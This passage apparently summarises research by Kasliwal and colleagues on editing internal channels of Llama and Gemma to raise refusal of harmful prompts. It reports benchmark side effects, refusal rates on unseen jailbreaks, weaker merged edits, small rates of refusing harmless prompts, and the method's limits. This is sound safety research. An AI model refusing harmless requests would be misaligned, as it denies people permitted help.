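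The edits had modest side effects on general benchmarks. In Llama and Gemma, MMLU scores stayed within 1.5 points of the original and GSM8K scores within 2.5, while an instruction-following score fell by up to 8.5 points. On a set of jailbreaks unlike the training prompts, the edits raised Llama's refusal rate from 32.0% to between 53.4% and 92.4%, depending on the category. Kasliwal and colleagues used only one random seed and didn't test attacks designed against the edited model.

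Merging edits weakened them in Gemma. A model edited for both sexual content and health refused 82.2% of harmful sexual prompts, compared with 88.2% when edited for sexual content alone, and 39.6% of harmful health prompts, compared with 53.0% when edited for health alone. It also refused fewer harmless prompts, 1.6% compared with about 6%, so the merged edit may simply have been milder.

Kasliwal and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't give a complete causal account and that other pathways for refusal may remain. The scores rank channels by their effect on the model's predictions, but don't show which channels respond to a harmful request and which help word the refusal. A developer who wants to know why the edited model refuses a particular harmless question would still have to trace the computation behind that refusal.
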